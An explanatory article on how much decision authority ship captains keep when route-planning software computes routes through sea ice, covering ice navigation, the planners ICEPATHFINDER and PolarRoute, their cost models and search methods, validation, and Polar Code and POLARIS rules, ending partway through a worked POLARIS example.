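# How much decision authority ship captains keep when AI systems plan routes in ice-covered waters

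## The captain, the ice and the route planner

Route planning in ice-covered waters means choosing a ship's path through or around sea ice. The captain, whom the law calls the master, has traditionally done this with charts, forecasts and experience. Software called a route planner can now do part of this work. It uses ice, weather and depth data and a description of the ship to compute a route, usually as a line of waypoints (positions given as coordinates). An officer can load these into ECDIS, the electronic chart system on which the crew draws and monitors the ship's route. The captain's authority depends a good deal on whether the computed route is one more piece of information on the bridge or the path the ship will follow unless somebody stops it.

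More ships now sail in the Arctic. In 2025, 1,812 ships entered the Arctic waters covered by the Polar Code, the international rules for polar shipping, according to Arctic Council figures in MarineLink's *Arctic Shipping Increased to Record High in 2025* (2026). That was 40% more than in 2013, and the distance sailed nearly doubled, to 11.9 million nautical miles. Many of these ships probably met little ice, because 1,060 of them were there in September, when the ice is at its smallest extent.

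### Why ice changes the choice of route

In open water a ship can cross almost any stretch that is deep enough, so the planner mostly trades distance against weather. In ice the shortest route may be impassable. The Canadian Coast Guard advises in its manual for mariners, *Ice Navigation in Canadian Waters* (2025), that a longer route through open water is often the fastest and safest way to port, and that a shorter passage through ice may burn more fuel. A captain also can't safely make up lost time by going faster, because the force of an impact with ice grows with the square of the speed. An increase from 8 to 12 knots more than doubles it.

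The form of the ice matters as well as the amount. The Government of Canada's *Ice glossary* defines level ice as ice unaffected by deformation. Ridged ice, which pressure has broken and piled up into ridges or walls, is much harder to pass. It can also look harmless, since a ridge standing 1 or 2 metres above the surrounding ice may reach several metres down, according to the Canadian Coast Guard. Mariners give ice concentration in tenths of the water surface covered, so at 10/10 no water is visible. A floe is a flat piece of ice at least 20 metres across, and a lead is a passage through the ice that a ship can navigate.

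When wind or current presses an ice field together, which mariners call compression, ridges form and leads and channels close. An icebreaker's track is only a little wider than the icebreaker, and at ice concentrations above 9/10 under pressure, the track closes so quickly that the ship following gets stuck. A ship surrounded by ice and unable to move is beset, and it drifts with the ice.

Some ships can get through ice that would stop others. A ship's ice class is a rating of how strongly it is built for ice and, in some systems, how much power it has. The Coast Guard's rule of thumb is that an unstrengthened ship with an open-water speed of about 12 knots can become hopelessly trapped in dense but fairly light ice. A strengthened ship with adequate power should get through first-year ice (no more than one winter's growth) that covers 6/10 to 7/10 of the water.

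POLARIS is one of three systems that Transport Canada (2025) lists for judging what a ship can do in given ice. It appears in guidance from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets rules for shipping. Captains do not always stay within its limits. *Integrating Regional Ice Charts and Copernicus Sea Ice Products for Navigation Risk* (2025) applied POLARIS to the broadcast positions of ships without ice strengthening in Alaskan waters and found that about 36% of the positions in ice-affected water scored below zero, which signals elevated risk. A negative score does not mean that an accident happened, and the figure does not show whether those captains misjudged the ice or knew something about it that was missing from the chart.

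On an ice chart, an ice service outlines areas of ice and gives the concentration and type of ice in each. The chart is always somewhat out of date. In *Midnight amongst the ice*, Maiwenn Beadle recalls a night as captain of the *Nansen Explorer* off East Greenland. The chart, issued 24 hours earlier, showed a band of ice north of the ship. By midnight the current had carried the band south, and it lay across the radar screen six miles ahead. Beadle had expected that drift and left a night order to approach the coast from the south, but somebody on watch had missed the order. The band was a few miles wide, with floes up to two metres thick covering seven or eight tenths of the water. The *Nansen Explorer* had the ice class to push through and did so, where an ordinary ship would have had to turn back and go round.

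Mistakes have worse consequences where help is scarce. The Canadian Coast Guard has a limited number of icebreakers and cannot always send one at short notice. In the Baltic, captains often struggle to decide when to ask for one. Aalto University's *Charting the Future of Winter Navigation* (2025), by Mahsrura Musharraf, describes how a captain who calls too late may already be stuck, while calling too early may draw an icebreaker away from another ship.

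### Who takes part in the choice

The captain commands the ship and is legally responsible for it, but seldom decides a route alone. Watch officers, who take turns in charge of the bridge, handle the ship from hour to hour. Beadle's officers had authority to alter course, and the second officer kept control of the ship's movements even after the captain came to the bridge. Beadle regards the officer's timely call as the critical decision of that night. Some ships also carry an ice navigator, a specialist who advises a captain with less ice experience.

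The ship's operator and the charterer, the firm that hires the ship, have an interest in computed routes because they care about arrival times and fuel. MarineLink's *AI at Sea* reports a claim by NAPA, a maritime software firm, that route optimisation saved $40,200 on a 34-day voyage from Suez to China. The voyage was ice-free, and NAPA measured the saving against a simulated standard route.

How much control people ashore have over the route is harder to establish. *User-centred Analysis to Inform the Development of Ice Navigation Decision Support Technologies* (Thistle, Smith and Veitch, 2025) analysed interviews with nine crew members of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker. That crew set its own priorities, with safety first and usually time second, and needed no approval from management to leave a planned route. The crew said this differed from commercial shipping, but they were government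 mariners from a single ship talking about other people's employers, so their remark is only weak evidence about merchant captains. Still, it suggests that a captain's freedom to leave a route depends on the employer as well as on the software.

When an icebreaker escorts a merchant ship, the icebreaker's commanding officer directs the operation, sets the distance between the ships and decides the order of ships in a convoy. The Canadian Coast Guard escorts only ships that cooperate fully. In the Baltic, icebreakers also give winter traffic a line of waypoints called the DIRWAY, or "directed way".

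Coastal authorities also recommend routes. In Canada, an official called the Ice Superintendent recommends them from shore, using the latest ice information. The Coast Guard's wording about these routes is not quite consistent. One passage advises mariners to adjust their course to the recommended route, while another lists following it among the conditions a ship must meet before entering an ice field. The chapter's guidance on passage planning adds that nothing in it supersedes the mariner's authority. A captain could fairly read all this as advice to be followed unless there is good reason not to.

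### The planning cycle

In 1999 the IMO adopted its *Guidelines for Voyage Planning*, and it asked governments to bring them to the attention of shipowners, operators, companies and pilots as well as masters. The IMO guidelines treat the watch kept on the ship's progress as part of the plan, of equal importance with drawing it up. The work has four stages, which International Registries, a company that administers a ship registry, lists for the ships under its flag:

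1. Appraisal: gathering all the information that bears on the voyage.
2. Planning: laying out the whole voyage in detail, from berth to berth.
3. Execution: carrying out the plan.
4. Monitoring: checking the ship's progress against it.

The Canadian Coast Guard's *Voyage Planning for Vessels Intending to Navigate in Canada's Northern Waters* states that Canadian regulations require the master to plan the voyage before sailing and to take the document's guidelines into account.

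In ice, the crew goes through the cycle at two scales. The Canadian Coast Guard divides planning into a strategic phase, done in port or open water and perhaps weeks before the ship meets ice, and a tactical phase, done near or in the ice. Strategic planning relies on forecasts and records of past ice seasons. The navigator marks the chart with the expected ice edge, iceberg areas and places where environmental limits apply. Tactical planning uses fresh ice charts, radar, the view from the bridge and sometimes a helicopter. The navigator looks for leads and keeps the track away from ridges and areas where pressure may build.

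The navigator must then check that track for depth, because the easiest route through the ice may cross shallow or unsurveyed water. As of March 2021, modern and adequate depth surveys covered only 15% of the area where Canada's Arctic ship-reporting system operates.

Thistle and colleagues report that the icebreaker's crew plotted each route twice, in ECDIS and on paper, because the electronic charts were too coarse for some of the areas where the ship worked. The ship's ECDIS could not display ice charts or satellite images under the route, so a navigator had to study them elsewhere, remember what mattered and place the waypoints. Under way, the crew followed the route only approximately and did not update the plan for minor changes. Anyone who later compared the ship's track with the route in ECDIS would find departures that the crew considered ordinary navigation.

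The researchers think these navigators drew on past voyages to imagine what would happen if they took a certain action, and settled on something workable without ranking the alternatives. A planner searches for the best route by some measure, so its result may differ from the captain's choice even when neither is wrong.

### Four ways to divide the work

A computed route determines less of a ship's path in ice than in open water, because much of the navigation happens between waypoints. The Canadian Coast Guard describes close-range work in ice as an interactive process that does not suit traditional passage planning. Ice is a poor radar target beyond 3 to 4 nautical miles, which gives a ship travelling at 10 knots roughly twenty minutes' warning. Within that distance, an officer chooses a path between floes by eye and radar, whatever the planned route. Planning a route for a voyage or a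 day's run is therefore a separate task from steering between floes, and a crew may leave the planning to software while still doing the steering themselves.

For either task, decision authority can be split between the captain and the software in four ways. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the captain does nothing.

| Division of the work | What the software supplies | If the captain does nothing |
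|---|---|---|
| The planner informs | Ice, weather or risk information, without a proposed route | There is no route until someone on board draws one |
| The planner recommends and the captain chooses | One proposed route, or several | The ship does not take the proposed route |
| The route stands unless the captain objects | A route already in force as the ship's plan | The ship follows it |
| The planner steers under supervision | Orders to rudder and engine | The ship carries on until a person intervenes |

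Some of the tools now in use or under study only provide information. Examples are the satellite images and ice charts on the Canadian icebreaker, as would be the chart overlay that Thistle and colleagues propose. Aalto University describes models that learn from past ship movements, ice charts and weather reports to predict when a ship is likely to need an icebreaker. These models can alert the authorities early, but they don't set the ship's route.

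The best-documented route planner for ice only recommends routes. The British Antarctic Survey, which runs the United Kingdom's polar research ships, installed it on the RRS *Sir David Attenborough* in November 2022. It computed safe and fuel-efficient routes from ice and weather data and the ship's capabilities. *With artificial intelligence through Antarctic pack ice* (Wenger, 2022) reported that the captain and ice pilots could consider its suggestions and that the captain still made the decision. The Maritime Executive's *British Antarctic Survey Tests AI Weather Routing for Ice* (2022) likewise reported that the final decision stayed with the master and the watch officers. Both reports date from the start of the trial, so they are evidence of how the work was meant to be divided, not of what the officers did once they began receiving routes.

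A more recent research system, proposed in *An Autonomous GeoAI Agent for Arctic Eco-Navigation* (2026), has the same general form. It first excludes routes it treats as unacceptable, such as those too close to shore for a large ship, then compares the rest on distance, shallow water, ice, waves and harm to habitat. The user can ask for a single best route or a set of reasonable compromises. A human still chooses the criteria and the weight of each, but that person need not be the captain. If an office ashore sets the weights, the captain chooses among routes that already reflect the office's priorities.

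Routes that stand unless the captain objects are harder to find in ice. The nearest current product is for ordinary ocean shipping. ZeroNorth (2026), a maritime software company, announced an AI agent that drafts the voyage plan, communicates with the master, revises the plan based on the master's feedback and keeps the operator ashore informed. This may be only a recommendation with automated correspondence, since ZeroNorth does not say whether the plan stands if the master doesn't reply. A computed route could become a similar default in ice if an authority such as Canada's ice office issued it as its own recommendation.

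Software that steers in ice is still at the research stage, and it works at the scale of floes. *AUTO-IceNav* (2024) presents a local navigation strategy for autonomous ships in broken ice, which its developers ran in a simulator. *A black-box-model-enhanced interaction method for water-wave scattering* (2026) also works among floes, but its output is a recommended path. The method uses the shelter of the ice to look for the path with the lowest waves. In its example, the ship can move only right or up across a grid, so the resulting path is not one an officer could follow.

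Most of the planners described for ice are therefore advisory. The sample is small and leans towards research ships and prototypes, and these sources include no count of the planners carried by merchant ships in ice. A captain can still come under pressure to follow an advisory route when the company, the charterer or an ice office has seen it and expects the ship to take it.

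## How a planner computes a route through ice

Before a recommended route reaches the bridge, people have chosen the ice data, described the ship, ruled out some areas and told the software what to minimise. A captain who can find out what they chose can check those choices. Otherwise, the captain can only compare the route with the one he or she would have drawn.

Most planners for ice work in roughly the same way. The software divides the sea into cells, calculates a penalty for a particular ship crossing each one, searches for the chain of cells to the destination with the lowest total penalty, and draws that route on a map. Two systems that work this way have published methods.

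ICEPATHFINDER is a planner for the Baltic. *Finding safe and efficient shipping routes in ice-covered waters* (2019) introduced it as a package for MATLAB, an engineering software environment. The code is open source, but it is unclear whether anyone maintains it or uses it at sea today.

PolarRoute is the British Antarctic Survey's route planner for the *Sir David Attenborough*. Radio Canada International's *AI tool developed for polar shipping to help vessels reduce emissions* (2022) reported that the developers expected it to be in use in Antarctica within two years, and that their work on routes through complex ice would run until March 2025. In June 2026, the project page, British Antarctic Survey's *PolarRoute*, offered version 1.1.10 of the code under a licence that lets anyone use it. It is unclear whether the ship's officers use it today.

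The table lists the main choices that people made for each planner, as its developers describe them.

| What somebody has to choose | ICEPATHFINDER | PolarRoute |
|---|---|---|
| Source of ice data | The Finnish Meteorological Institute's ice model, every six hours | Satellite ice concentration, averaged over 14 days in the published tests |
| Ship model | One ship of the Baltic ice class IA Super | The *Sir David Attenborough*, from its specification and summary fuel figures |
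| Areas ruled out | Water too shallow for the ship | Shallow water, and cells with an average ice concentration above 80% |
| What to minimise | Travel time | Travel time, fuel or battery use |

### Ice data, depth and the grid

ICEPATHFINDER works on square cells 1 nautical mile wide. In *Sea Captains' Views on Automated Ship Route Optimization in Ice-covered Waters*, Lehtola, Montewka and Salokannel (2019) combined the ice data for each cell with the water depth and the ship's draught (how far the hull reaches below the surface). The planner treats level and ridged ice separately. The captains' ice charts showed all ridged areas in the same red, although some were much worse than others.

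The planner also includes an estimate of how ships help one another by leaving channels in the ice. Its developers derived the estimate from past AIS data, the positions that ships broadcast by radio. It therefore describes typical traffic, and a channel it implies may not be there when a ship sails.

PolarRoute starts with large cells and splits a cell into four when conditions inside it vary a lot. It repeats this until it reaches a set limit, so the cells are smallest where the ice or the seabed is most complicated. In *Autonomous Passage Planning for a Polar Vessel*, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) filled these cells with satellite measurements of ice concentration, a worldwide depth map, and average currents for 2005 to 2010. Satellites couldn't measure ice thickness directly in the Antarctic, so the researchers used coarse approximations from observations made on site. They left wind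 for future work.

Other planners use other ice products, which can change the route. *Hybrid Quantum Annealing Approach for High-Dimensional and Multi-Criteria Constrained Quadratic Optimization* (2025), a study of Arctic routing, takes ice thickness, age, drift and concentration, as well as snow depth, from a European ocean forecast. That forecast gives one value a day for each cell, and the cells measure about 5 nautical miles from north to south, so a narrow lead could easily not show up. The Alaskan study of POLARIS scores, *Integrating Regional Ice Charts and Copernicus Sea Ice Products for Navigation Risk*, also treats the choice of ice dataset as critical to the calculated risk.

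Ice also changes while the ship is under way. ICEPATHFINDER accounts for this by moving from one time layer of the grid to the next as the voyage proceeds. Smith and colleagues instead planned the whole route using ice data averaged over a period. To test how much the averaging mattered, they planned routes between a set of Antarctic waypoints for every month of 2019, using averaging periods of 2 to 56 days. They then compared each route with the original satellite data for the dates when the ship would have passed, and counted a violation wherever the route came close to ice above the ship's limit.

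On one example route, from Marguerite Bay to the east coast of the Weddell Sea, 3.6% of the points were in violation with a 7-day average and 4.4% with a 28-day average. The researchers chose 14 days because most of their routes took less time than that. They acknowledge that this assumes conditions never change during a voyage, and suggest planning again when the ice changes. The test also favored the planner, because each averaging period seems to have begun on the day of departure, so the planner had observations for days on which a real captain would have had only a forecast.

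### What each cell costs the ship

A ship performance model estimates a ship's speed, and sometimes its fuel use, from the ice in a cell. Lehtola and colleagues distinguish models that calculate the physics of breaking ice, models fitted to measurements from a particular ship, and models built from expert judgement. A model fitted to measurements is accurate for that ship in the kinds of ice it encountered, but may miss the effects of compression, old channels or a nearby icebreaker, which are hard to record. Expert models mainly assess whether a ship can pass safely, with speed secondary.

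PolarRoute uses physics. Smith and colleagues calculate R, the resistance of the ice against the hull, as

R = ½ K ρ B t V² Cⁿ

where ρ is the density of the ice, B the width of the ship, t the thickness of the ice, V the ship's speed and C the fraction of the water that ice covers. The coefficient K is

K = k (V / √(9.81 t C))ᵇ

with 9.81 standing for gravity in metric units. The remaining constants depend on the shape of the hull. For a slender hull, k is 4.4, b is −0.8267 and n is 2. For a blunt one they are 16.1, −1.7937 and 3.

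If the ice concentration doubles from 40% to 80% at the same speed and thickness, resistance becomes about five times greater with the slender-hull constants and about fifteen times greater with the blunt-hull constants. Whoever sets up the ship in the software chooses which constants to use, and that choice could move a route well away from the ice or some way into it.

The software then compares the resistance with the maximum the ship should have to overcome. For the *Sir David Attenborough*, the researchers took this limit from the ship's specification, which gives a speed of 3 knots through level ice 1 metre thick. If the resistance at the normal cruising speed of 13 knots would exceed the limit, the software lowers the speed until the resistance is within it. It calculates the time to cross the cell from the distance and the resulting speed, adjusted for current.

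Fuel needs a further formula. Daily use in tonnes is

U = 0.113V² − 0.132V + 0.003R² + 0.042R + 6.0

with V in knots and R in kilonewtons. At 13 knots in open water this comes to about 23 tonnes a day, 6 of which go on heating, lighting and other essential services. Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to summary figures, because the ship had made its first Antarctic voyage only in January 2022 and there were few measurements. They expected to improve it as the ship gathered data. A captain looking at a fuel estimate would want to know whether anybody has since done so.

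ICEPATHFINDER uses a ship model by Kuuliala, Kujala and colleagues (2017), which combines a simulation of the ship's motion with probabilities for the ridges it will meet. The model produces a range of possible results, but the planner's speed map shows only one speed for each place, so the captain does not see how wide the range was.

The planner excludes some cells entirely and never assigns them a cost. PolarRoute, for example, excludes cells with an average ice concentration above 80%, and another planner could use a minimum POLARIS score in the same way. Smith and colleagues call the 80% limit conservative. The ship can break first-year ice about a metre thick, so its captain might well consider some of the excluded water passable. The average can also hide denser ice, since a cell just under the limit may contain a belt of ice well above it.

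### Searching for the cheapest route

With a cost for every cell, the planner can search for a route. ICEPATHFINDER uses a version of A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a network. For each cell n that the search has reached, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of getting from the start to that cell, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost. Their sum, f(n), is the estimated cost of the whole voyage through that cell. The search always continues from the cell with the lowest f(n).

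In an invented example, the cost is time and the ship's top speed is 12 knots. The ship can reach cell P in 2 hours, and P is 60 nautical miles from the destination. The rest would take 5 hours at top speed, so f, the estimated total time, is 7 hours. The ship can reach cell Q in 1.5 hours, but Q is 78 miles from the destination, which adds 6.5 hours and makes f 8. The search continues from P because its f is lower. If heavy ridges in the cells beyond P raise their f values to 8.6 or more, the search returns to Q, whose f is now lower.

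A* is certain to find the lowest-cost route on the grid if the estimate h never exceeds the true remaining cost. The time needed to travel the straight-line distance at top speed meets this condition, at least when currents don't help the ship along. The guarantee covers only the costs in the grid. If the ice data are wrong or the ship model overestimates what the ship can do, A* will find the best route for those inputs, which may not be the best route for the actual ship and ice.

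PolarRoute uses Dijkstra's algorithm, an older method that works like A* with h set to zero. It searches outward from the start in order of path cost alone and finds an equally good route, usually after examining more cells than A*. PolarRoute also calculates the best place to cross the boundary between neighbouring cells, because a current can make it better to cross a little to one side.

PolarRoute first plots a route through the centres of grid cells. Such a route tends to zigzag, and where the cells are large the detours can add hundreds of kilometres. The software therefore smooths the route so that it follows the shortest line over the Earth's surface wherever ice and land allow. In tests by Smith and colleagues, smoothing reduced the calculated travel time by 6.12% on average, and only 0.8% of the routes showed no improvement.

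A smoothed route is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, and smoothing involves another human choice, which is how much heavier the ice may be than on the original route. According to the British Antarctic Survey's developer documentation, *Route Optimisation*, the code fixes this limit at 5%, so the route may not enter a new cell whose ice concentration is 5% worse than in the cells it started from. The user doesn't set this figure along with the waypoints, and an officer would have to read the documentation to learn that it exists.

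The developers of the two systems disagree about how well ICEPATHFINDER smooths its routes. *Finding safe and efficient shipping routes in ice-covered waters* presents the routes as independent of the grid, but Smith and colleagues argue that some grid points remain, especially where a route bends around ice or land. They were promoting their own method, but their objection is specific enough for others to check.

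### What appears on the screen

ICEPATHFINDER produces a set of waypoints and two maps. The speed map shows how fast the ship could go at each place, so a captain can see which parts of a ridged area are passable according to the model. The time map shows the expected time of arrival. One colour marks the best area, and the others show how many hours the ship would lose by leaving the computed route.

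The time map shows a captain who is considering a detour from the recommended route whether it would add ten minutes or ten hours, which a line of waypoints does not show. The captain can then weigh the added time against the reason for the detour. However, the estimate comes from the same ice data and ship model as the route, so it will be wrong in the same places. It also doesn't show what harm a more cautious route might prevent.

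PolarRoute gives a travel time and a fuel figure for each route. Smith and colleagues say that the properties of the grid can explain a route in as much detail as anyone needs. The software saves the complete grid with the route, but an officer on watch would need some way to read it, because a data file listing thousands of cells explains little on its own.

### What the planner minimises

The most important choice may be the objective, the quantity that the search minimizes. Smith and colleagues give the example of the *Sir David Attenborough* sailing from Marguerite Bay to the Falkland Islands, with two stops for scientific work. On the quickest route, the ship breaks through ice in a narrow channel called the Gullet. The route that uses the least fuel goes around Adelaide Island, which takes about 3 hours longer but saves 7.2 tonnes of fuel.

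Both routes are correct, and the software can't determine which one the voyage needs. A captain might also prefer to go around the island to stay out of a narrow, ice-filled channel, but neither figure accounts for that. PolarRoute's documentation lists travel time, fuel and battery use as objectives. Risk enters only through the limits on where the ship may go, so the planner treats all water inside those limits as equally safe.

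A second invented example shows what this can do to a recommendation. A ship can reach port by either of two routes.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100 nautical miles | 130 nautical miles |
| Average speed | 6 knots | 11 knots |
| Time under way | 16.7 hours | 11.8 hours |
| Help | Icebreaker nearby | Far from help |
| Wait if the ship is beset | No such risk in this example | 24 hours |

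A planner that minimises time under way picks B, which is almost 5 hours quicker. If the ship has a probability p of becoming beset on B and help takes 24 hours to arrive, the average time on B is 11.8 + 24p hours. Route A takes 16.7 hours, so it is faster on average once p exceeds about 20%. If help took 48 hours to arrive, the break-even point would fall to about 10%.

The planner that leaves out the wait picks B, whatever the risk of getting stuck. If the company ashore sees only the two travel times, a captain who takes A appears to be wasting 5 hours. The calculation that includes the wait is still incomplete, because it treats an hour stuck in the ice as no worse than an hour of sailing. A stuck ship may run aground, so a captain could reasonably choose A even when the risk of getting stuck on B is well below 20%.

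This omission was common when the two planners appeared. Montewka, Goerlandt and colleagues (2018) reported that route-finding tools usually described a ship's performance by its speed and rarely considered the probability of besetting, in which ice traps the ship. Smith and colleagues listed adding this probability as a priority for future work. Some planners do include risk. *A three-dimensional ant colony algorithm for multi-objective ice routing of a ship* (2022) describes one that minimises both fuel use and the total risk along the voyage, with ice that changes over time. Somebody must then decide how much extra fuel to use for a given reduction in risk.

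### What planners of 2025 and 2026 add

Researchers still use the basic method. *Trans-Arctic route feasibility on a pan-Arctic grid under bathymetric and sea-ice constraints* (2025) applies A* to the whole Arctic with limits on depth and ice. It describes the planner as a screening tool and a baseline for later planners that use forecasts. The tool could help a company decide whether a crossing is worth considering, but it isn't meant for choosing a day's track. *Traversability Analysis and Multivariate Optimal Path Planning in Dynamic Ice Fields* (Khan, Skjetne and Kim, 2025) deals with moving ice and describes its planner as a proof of concept.

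Much of the new work concerns the ice forecast. Machine-learning models learn from past ice how the cover is likely to change, and they can be faster and more accurate than conventional physical models. But Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *IceBench-S2S* that most of these models forecast well either daily ice only weeks ahead or monthly averages up to six months ahead. They think this severely limits the models' use in planning Arctic voyages, and they built a benchmark for daily forecasts over longer periods. A monthly average may help a company decide when to send a ship, but it gives little information about the ice on the day the ship arrives.

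For shorter periods, *Physics-Knowledge-Guided Hybrid Neural Learning for Arctic Sea Ice Concentration Evolution* (2026) combines machine learning with physical knowledge of sea ice. In 99 test cases, its forecasts had smaller errors than those of the other learned models in the comparison, measured against either of two ice datasets. The researchers left ice drift forecasts out of the inputs because drift depends on wind, currents and ice mechanics, and errors in forecasting it grow quickly. That is a serious gap for a captain, since drift carried the band of ice into the path of the *Nansen Explorer* within 24 hours of the chart.

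Other researchers have replaced the search with reinforcement learning, in which software tries many routes in a simulation and receives a numerical reward for each. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2025) describes such a planner for the Gulf of St. Lawrence, trained on a network of past ship traffic. It chooses both direction and speed, and it can handle many pairs of ports. The reward balances fuel, time, wind resistance and variety among routes but has no term for ice, so the planner is at most a step towards ice routing. The researchers had to choose how much each part of the reward counts, just as people choose the objective in A*, though a captain may find that choice harder to trace in a trained model.

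Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the routes ships have taken. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) evaluates this approach on ship tracks in the Canadian Arctic, using a grid of 14,206 hexagonal cells. At each step, the modelled ship can stay in its cell or move to one of up to six neighbouring cells. Where land or the edge of the grid blocks a move, the researchers manually set its probability to zero. A planner trained this way might learn experienced captains' unwritten habits. It might equally learn to follow the icebreaker's track without learning why ships did so, and then recommend the same track when the icebreaker is elsewhere.

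A planner can also use several forecasts at once. *Optimal mean-time path planning for unmanned underwater vehicles* (2026) presents a method for ocean currents that finds the path with the shortest average travel time across a set of possible forecasts. This path may differ from the best path under any single forecast, because it avoids places where a wrong forecast would cause a long delay. Applied to ships in ice, the method could account for some of the forecast uncertainty when choosing a route. Minimising the average is again a choice, though, and a captain who worries most about the worst forecast might want a different route.

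### Validating the ship model and the route planner

Validation here means checking a planner against something outside it. Lehtola and colleagues ask separately whether the ship performance model correctly predicts the ship's speed in given ice, and whether the routing tool, their name for the whole route planner, produces routes that suit the waters and traffic system in which the ship sails.

The ship model is easier to check, because researchers can compare its predictions with towing-tank tests or with the measured speeds of a real ship in ice. Li, Goerlandt and colleagues (2018), for example, checked several methods for level ice, ridged ice and channels against full-scale measurements from two ships. Such a test applies to the ships and ice it covered, so it is less reassuring to a captain whose ship has a different hull or less power.

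Even if the ship model predicts the right speed in every cell, the planner may send the ship far from the DIRWAY and the icebreakers' help. Researchers can check the whole planner by comparing its routes with past AIS tracks, which Lehtola and colleagues call passive validation. The tracks show where ships went but not why, and some of those ships may have been following orders or a channel another ship had broken. Lehtola and colleagues think a full validation must also compare the planner's routes with experts' decisions.

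Most planners were far from meeting that standard in 2019. Lehtola and colleagues reviewed 11 routing tools for ice, and their table lists five with a ship model validated with tests or measurements. Developers had checked the routes of two tools against historical traffic. One of these, which Kotovirta and colleagues described in *A system for route optimization in ice-covered waters*, had also been tested on board merchant ships in the Baltic. Only one of the 11 had been validated with expert knowledge.

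The tool by Liu and colleagues (2016) marks areas of the Canadian Arctic as safe or unsafe for a ship but doesn't give detailed speeds. Lehtola and colleagues reason that models of this type count as thoroughly validated because they are based on expert knowledge. Relying on that knowledge is a weaker test than separately asking captains whether they would take the routes.

Since then, researchers seem to have tested parts of the calculation more often than the finished recommendation. The 2026 forecasting study checked ice concentration against two datasets, which supports the forecast but not any route drawn from it. *Does Latent Context Help?* keeps the ships in its test data separate from those in its training data, so a model can't score well by memorising one ship's habits, but the test is still a comparison with past tracks. On the *Sir David Attenborough*, the captain and crew were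 giving the developers feedback on PolarRoute in November 2022. This is closer to what Lehtola and colleagues had in mind, but it isn't yet a result.

Smith and colleagues also compared PolarRoute's routes with published ones. Between two Indian research stations in East Antarctica, PolarRoute's route took 4.67 days, about 0.8 days less than another planner's, even though its ship was slower. Their calculation left out wind, which the other planner included, and this may explain part of the difference. Both times came from models, and the comparison doesn't show that either ship could have achieved them.

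Their Baltic comparison is more informative. Smith and colleagues compared PolarRoute's route for a voyage from Kemi towards Stockholm in March 2011 with two routes that Lehtola's team had published, one computed and one attributed to an experienced seafarer. PolarRoute's route was closer to the seafarer's than to the team's computed route. The seafarer's route still differed, and Smith and colleagues concluded that it reflected information missing from their planner, possibly the position of shipping lanes.

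## The global and local requirements a route must meet

Besides being fast, a route may have to respect shipping lanes, port rules and the plans of icebreakers. Lehtola and colleagues call for checking a route planner against experts' decisions to make sure that its routes meet "all the global and local requirements of a transportation system".

The paper mentions global and local requirements as part of an argument about testing, not as a statement of legal duty. It doesn't list them, and the work it cites for the phrase is about validity in social science research. An experienced captain allows for rules and customs that may not be in the software, so a requirement may be missing when the captain's route differs from the computed one. The difference may also come from habit or caution, so someone has to find out the reason.

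Some requirements still apply when a ship moves from one sea to another, because they come from treaties or from the ship's own certificates. Others apply to one stretch of water and may change within a week. A planner can handle both kinds if someone supplies them as data. Otherwise the captain has to notice when the fastest route isn't allowed.

### Voyage planning in polar waters

SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, requires the master to plan the voyage before sailing. The plan must account for traffic lanes and other official routeing measures, leave enough sea room, and anticipate known hazards and bad weather. These duties apply in both the Baltic and the Arctic.

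The Polar Code adds duties in polar waters. The Liberian Registry (2023) states that the code applies to every ship with SOLAS certificates that intends to operate there, whatever its flag. Polar waters lie south of 60° S and, with large exceptions around Iceland and Norway, north of 60° N. The northern Baltic also extends well above 60° N, but the boundary of the code's Arctic waters runs north of Scandinavia, so the code doesn't apply to a voyage between Kemi and Stockholm.

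PAME's *Chapter 11*, a guide by the Arctic Council's working group on the marine environment, lists nine factors that the master must consider when planning a route under chapter 11 of the Polar Code. They include ice information, places of refuge where a damaged ship can shelter, the known areas and seasonal migration routes of marine mammals, and the ship's distance from help. Since 1 January 2026, a new chapter 11-1 has extended voyage planning duties to certain ships outside SOLAS.

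A planner could use much of this as data. A whale migration area, for example, could be a set of cells that the ship should avoid in certain months. Places of refuge are harder to encode, because whether a bay offers shelter depends on the wind, the ship's draught and the damage to the ship at the time.

Each ship under the code also carries a Polar Water Operational Manual, which describes what the ship can do and what the crew should do when conditions exceed its limits. The IMO's *Guidance on methodologies for assessing operational capabilities and limitations in ice* (2016) advises that the manual should include speed limits for risky ice, contingency plans and a safe distance from icebergs and other glacial ice. The manual is written for people, so route-planning software will apply its limits only if somebody enters them and updates them whenever the manual changes.

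A ship's Polar Ship Certificate states its operating limits. Some ships may enter only ice-free waters, so a planner can exclude every grid cell that contains ice. For others, the certificate refers to a method of scoring the ice, such as POLARIS.

### Scoring the ice with POLARIS

POLARIS gives each type of ice a risk value for a ship of a given ice class. The score for an area, called the Risk Index Outcome or RIO, is the sum of these values weighted by concentration:

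RIO = C₁ × RIV₁ + C₂ × RIV₂ + … + Cₙ × RIVₙ

Each C is the concentration of one ice type in tenths, and each RIV is that type's risk value. Open water counts as an ice type and has a value of 3 for every ship. The lowest value is −8, for an unstrengthened ship in ice that has survived several summers. The meaning of the total depends on the ship's ice class. The Polar Classes run from PC1, the strongest, to PC7.

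| Score | PC1 to PC7 | Lower ice classes and ships without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | Normal operation | Normal operation |
| From −10 to just below 0 | Elevated operational risk | Special consideration |
| Below −10 | Special consideration | Special consideration |

Where risk is elevated, the ship should slow down, to 11 knots for PC1 and 3 knots for PC6 and PC7. In areas subject to special consideration, the crew should use extreme caution and follow the procedures in the ship's manual, which should include changing course and slowing further. When planning a voyage, the crew should avoid areas subject to special consideration and generally avoid areas of elevated risk.

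As an invented example, suppose that a PC7 ship meets ice with these concentrations:

- 8/10 medium first-year ice, which is 70 to 120 centimetres thick
- 1/10 thin first-year ice in its second stage, which is 50 to 70 centimetres thick
- 1/10 open water

If the crew can confidently determine that the medium ice is less than a metre thick, the IMO's value for it is 0. The thin ice has a value of 1, so

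RIO = (8 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 4

This is normal operation. If the crew can't be confident, the value for the medium ice is −1, and

RIO = (8 × −1) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 3) = −4

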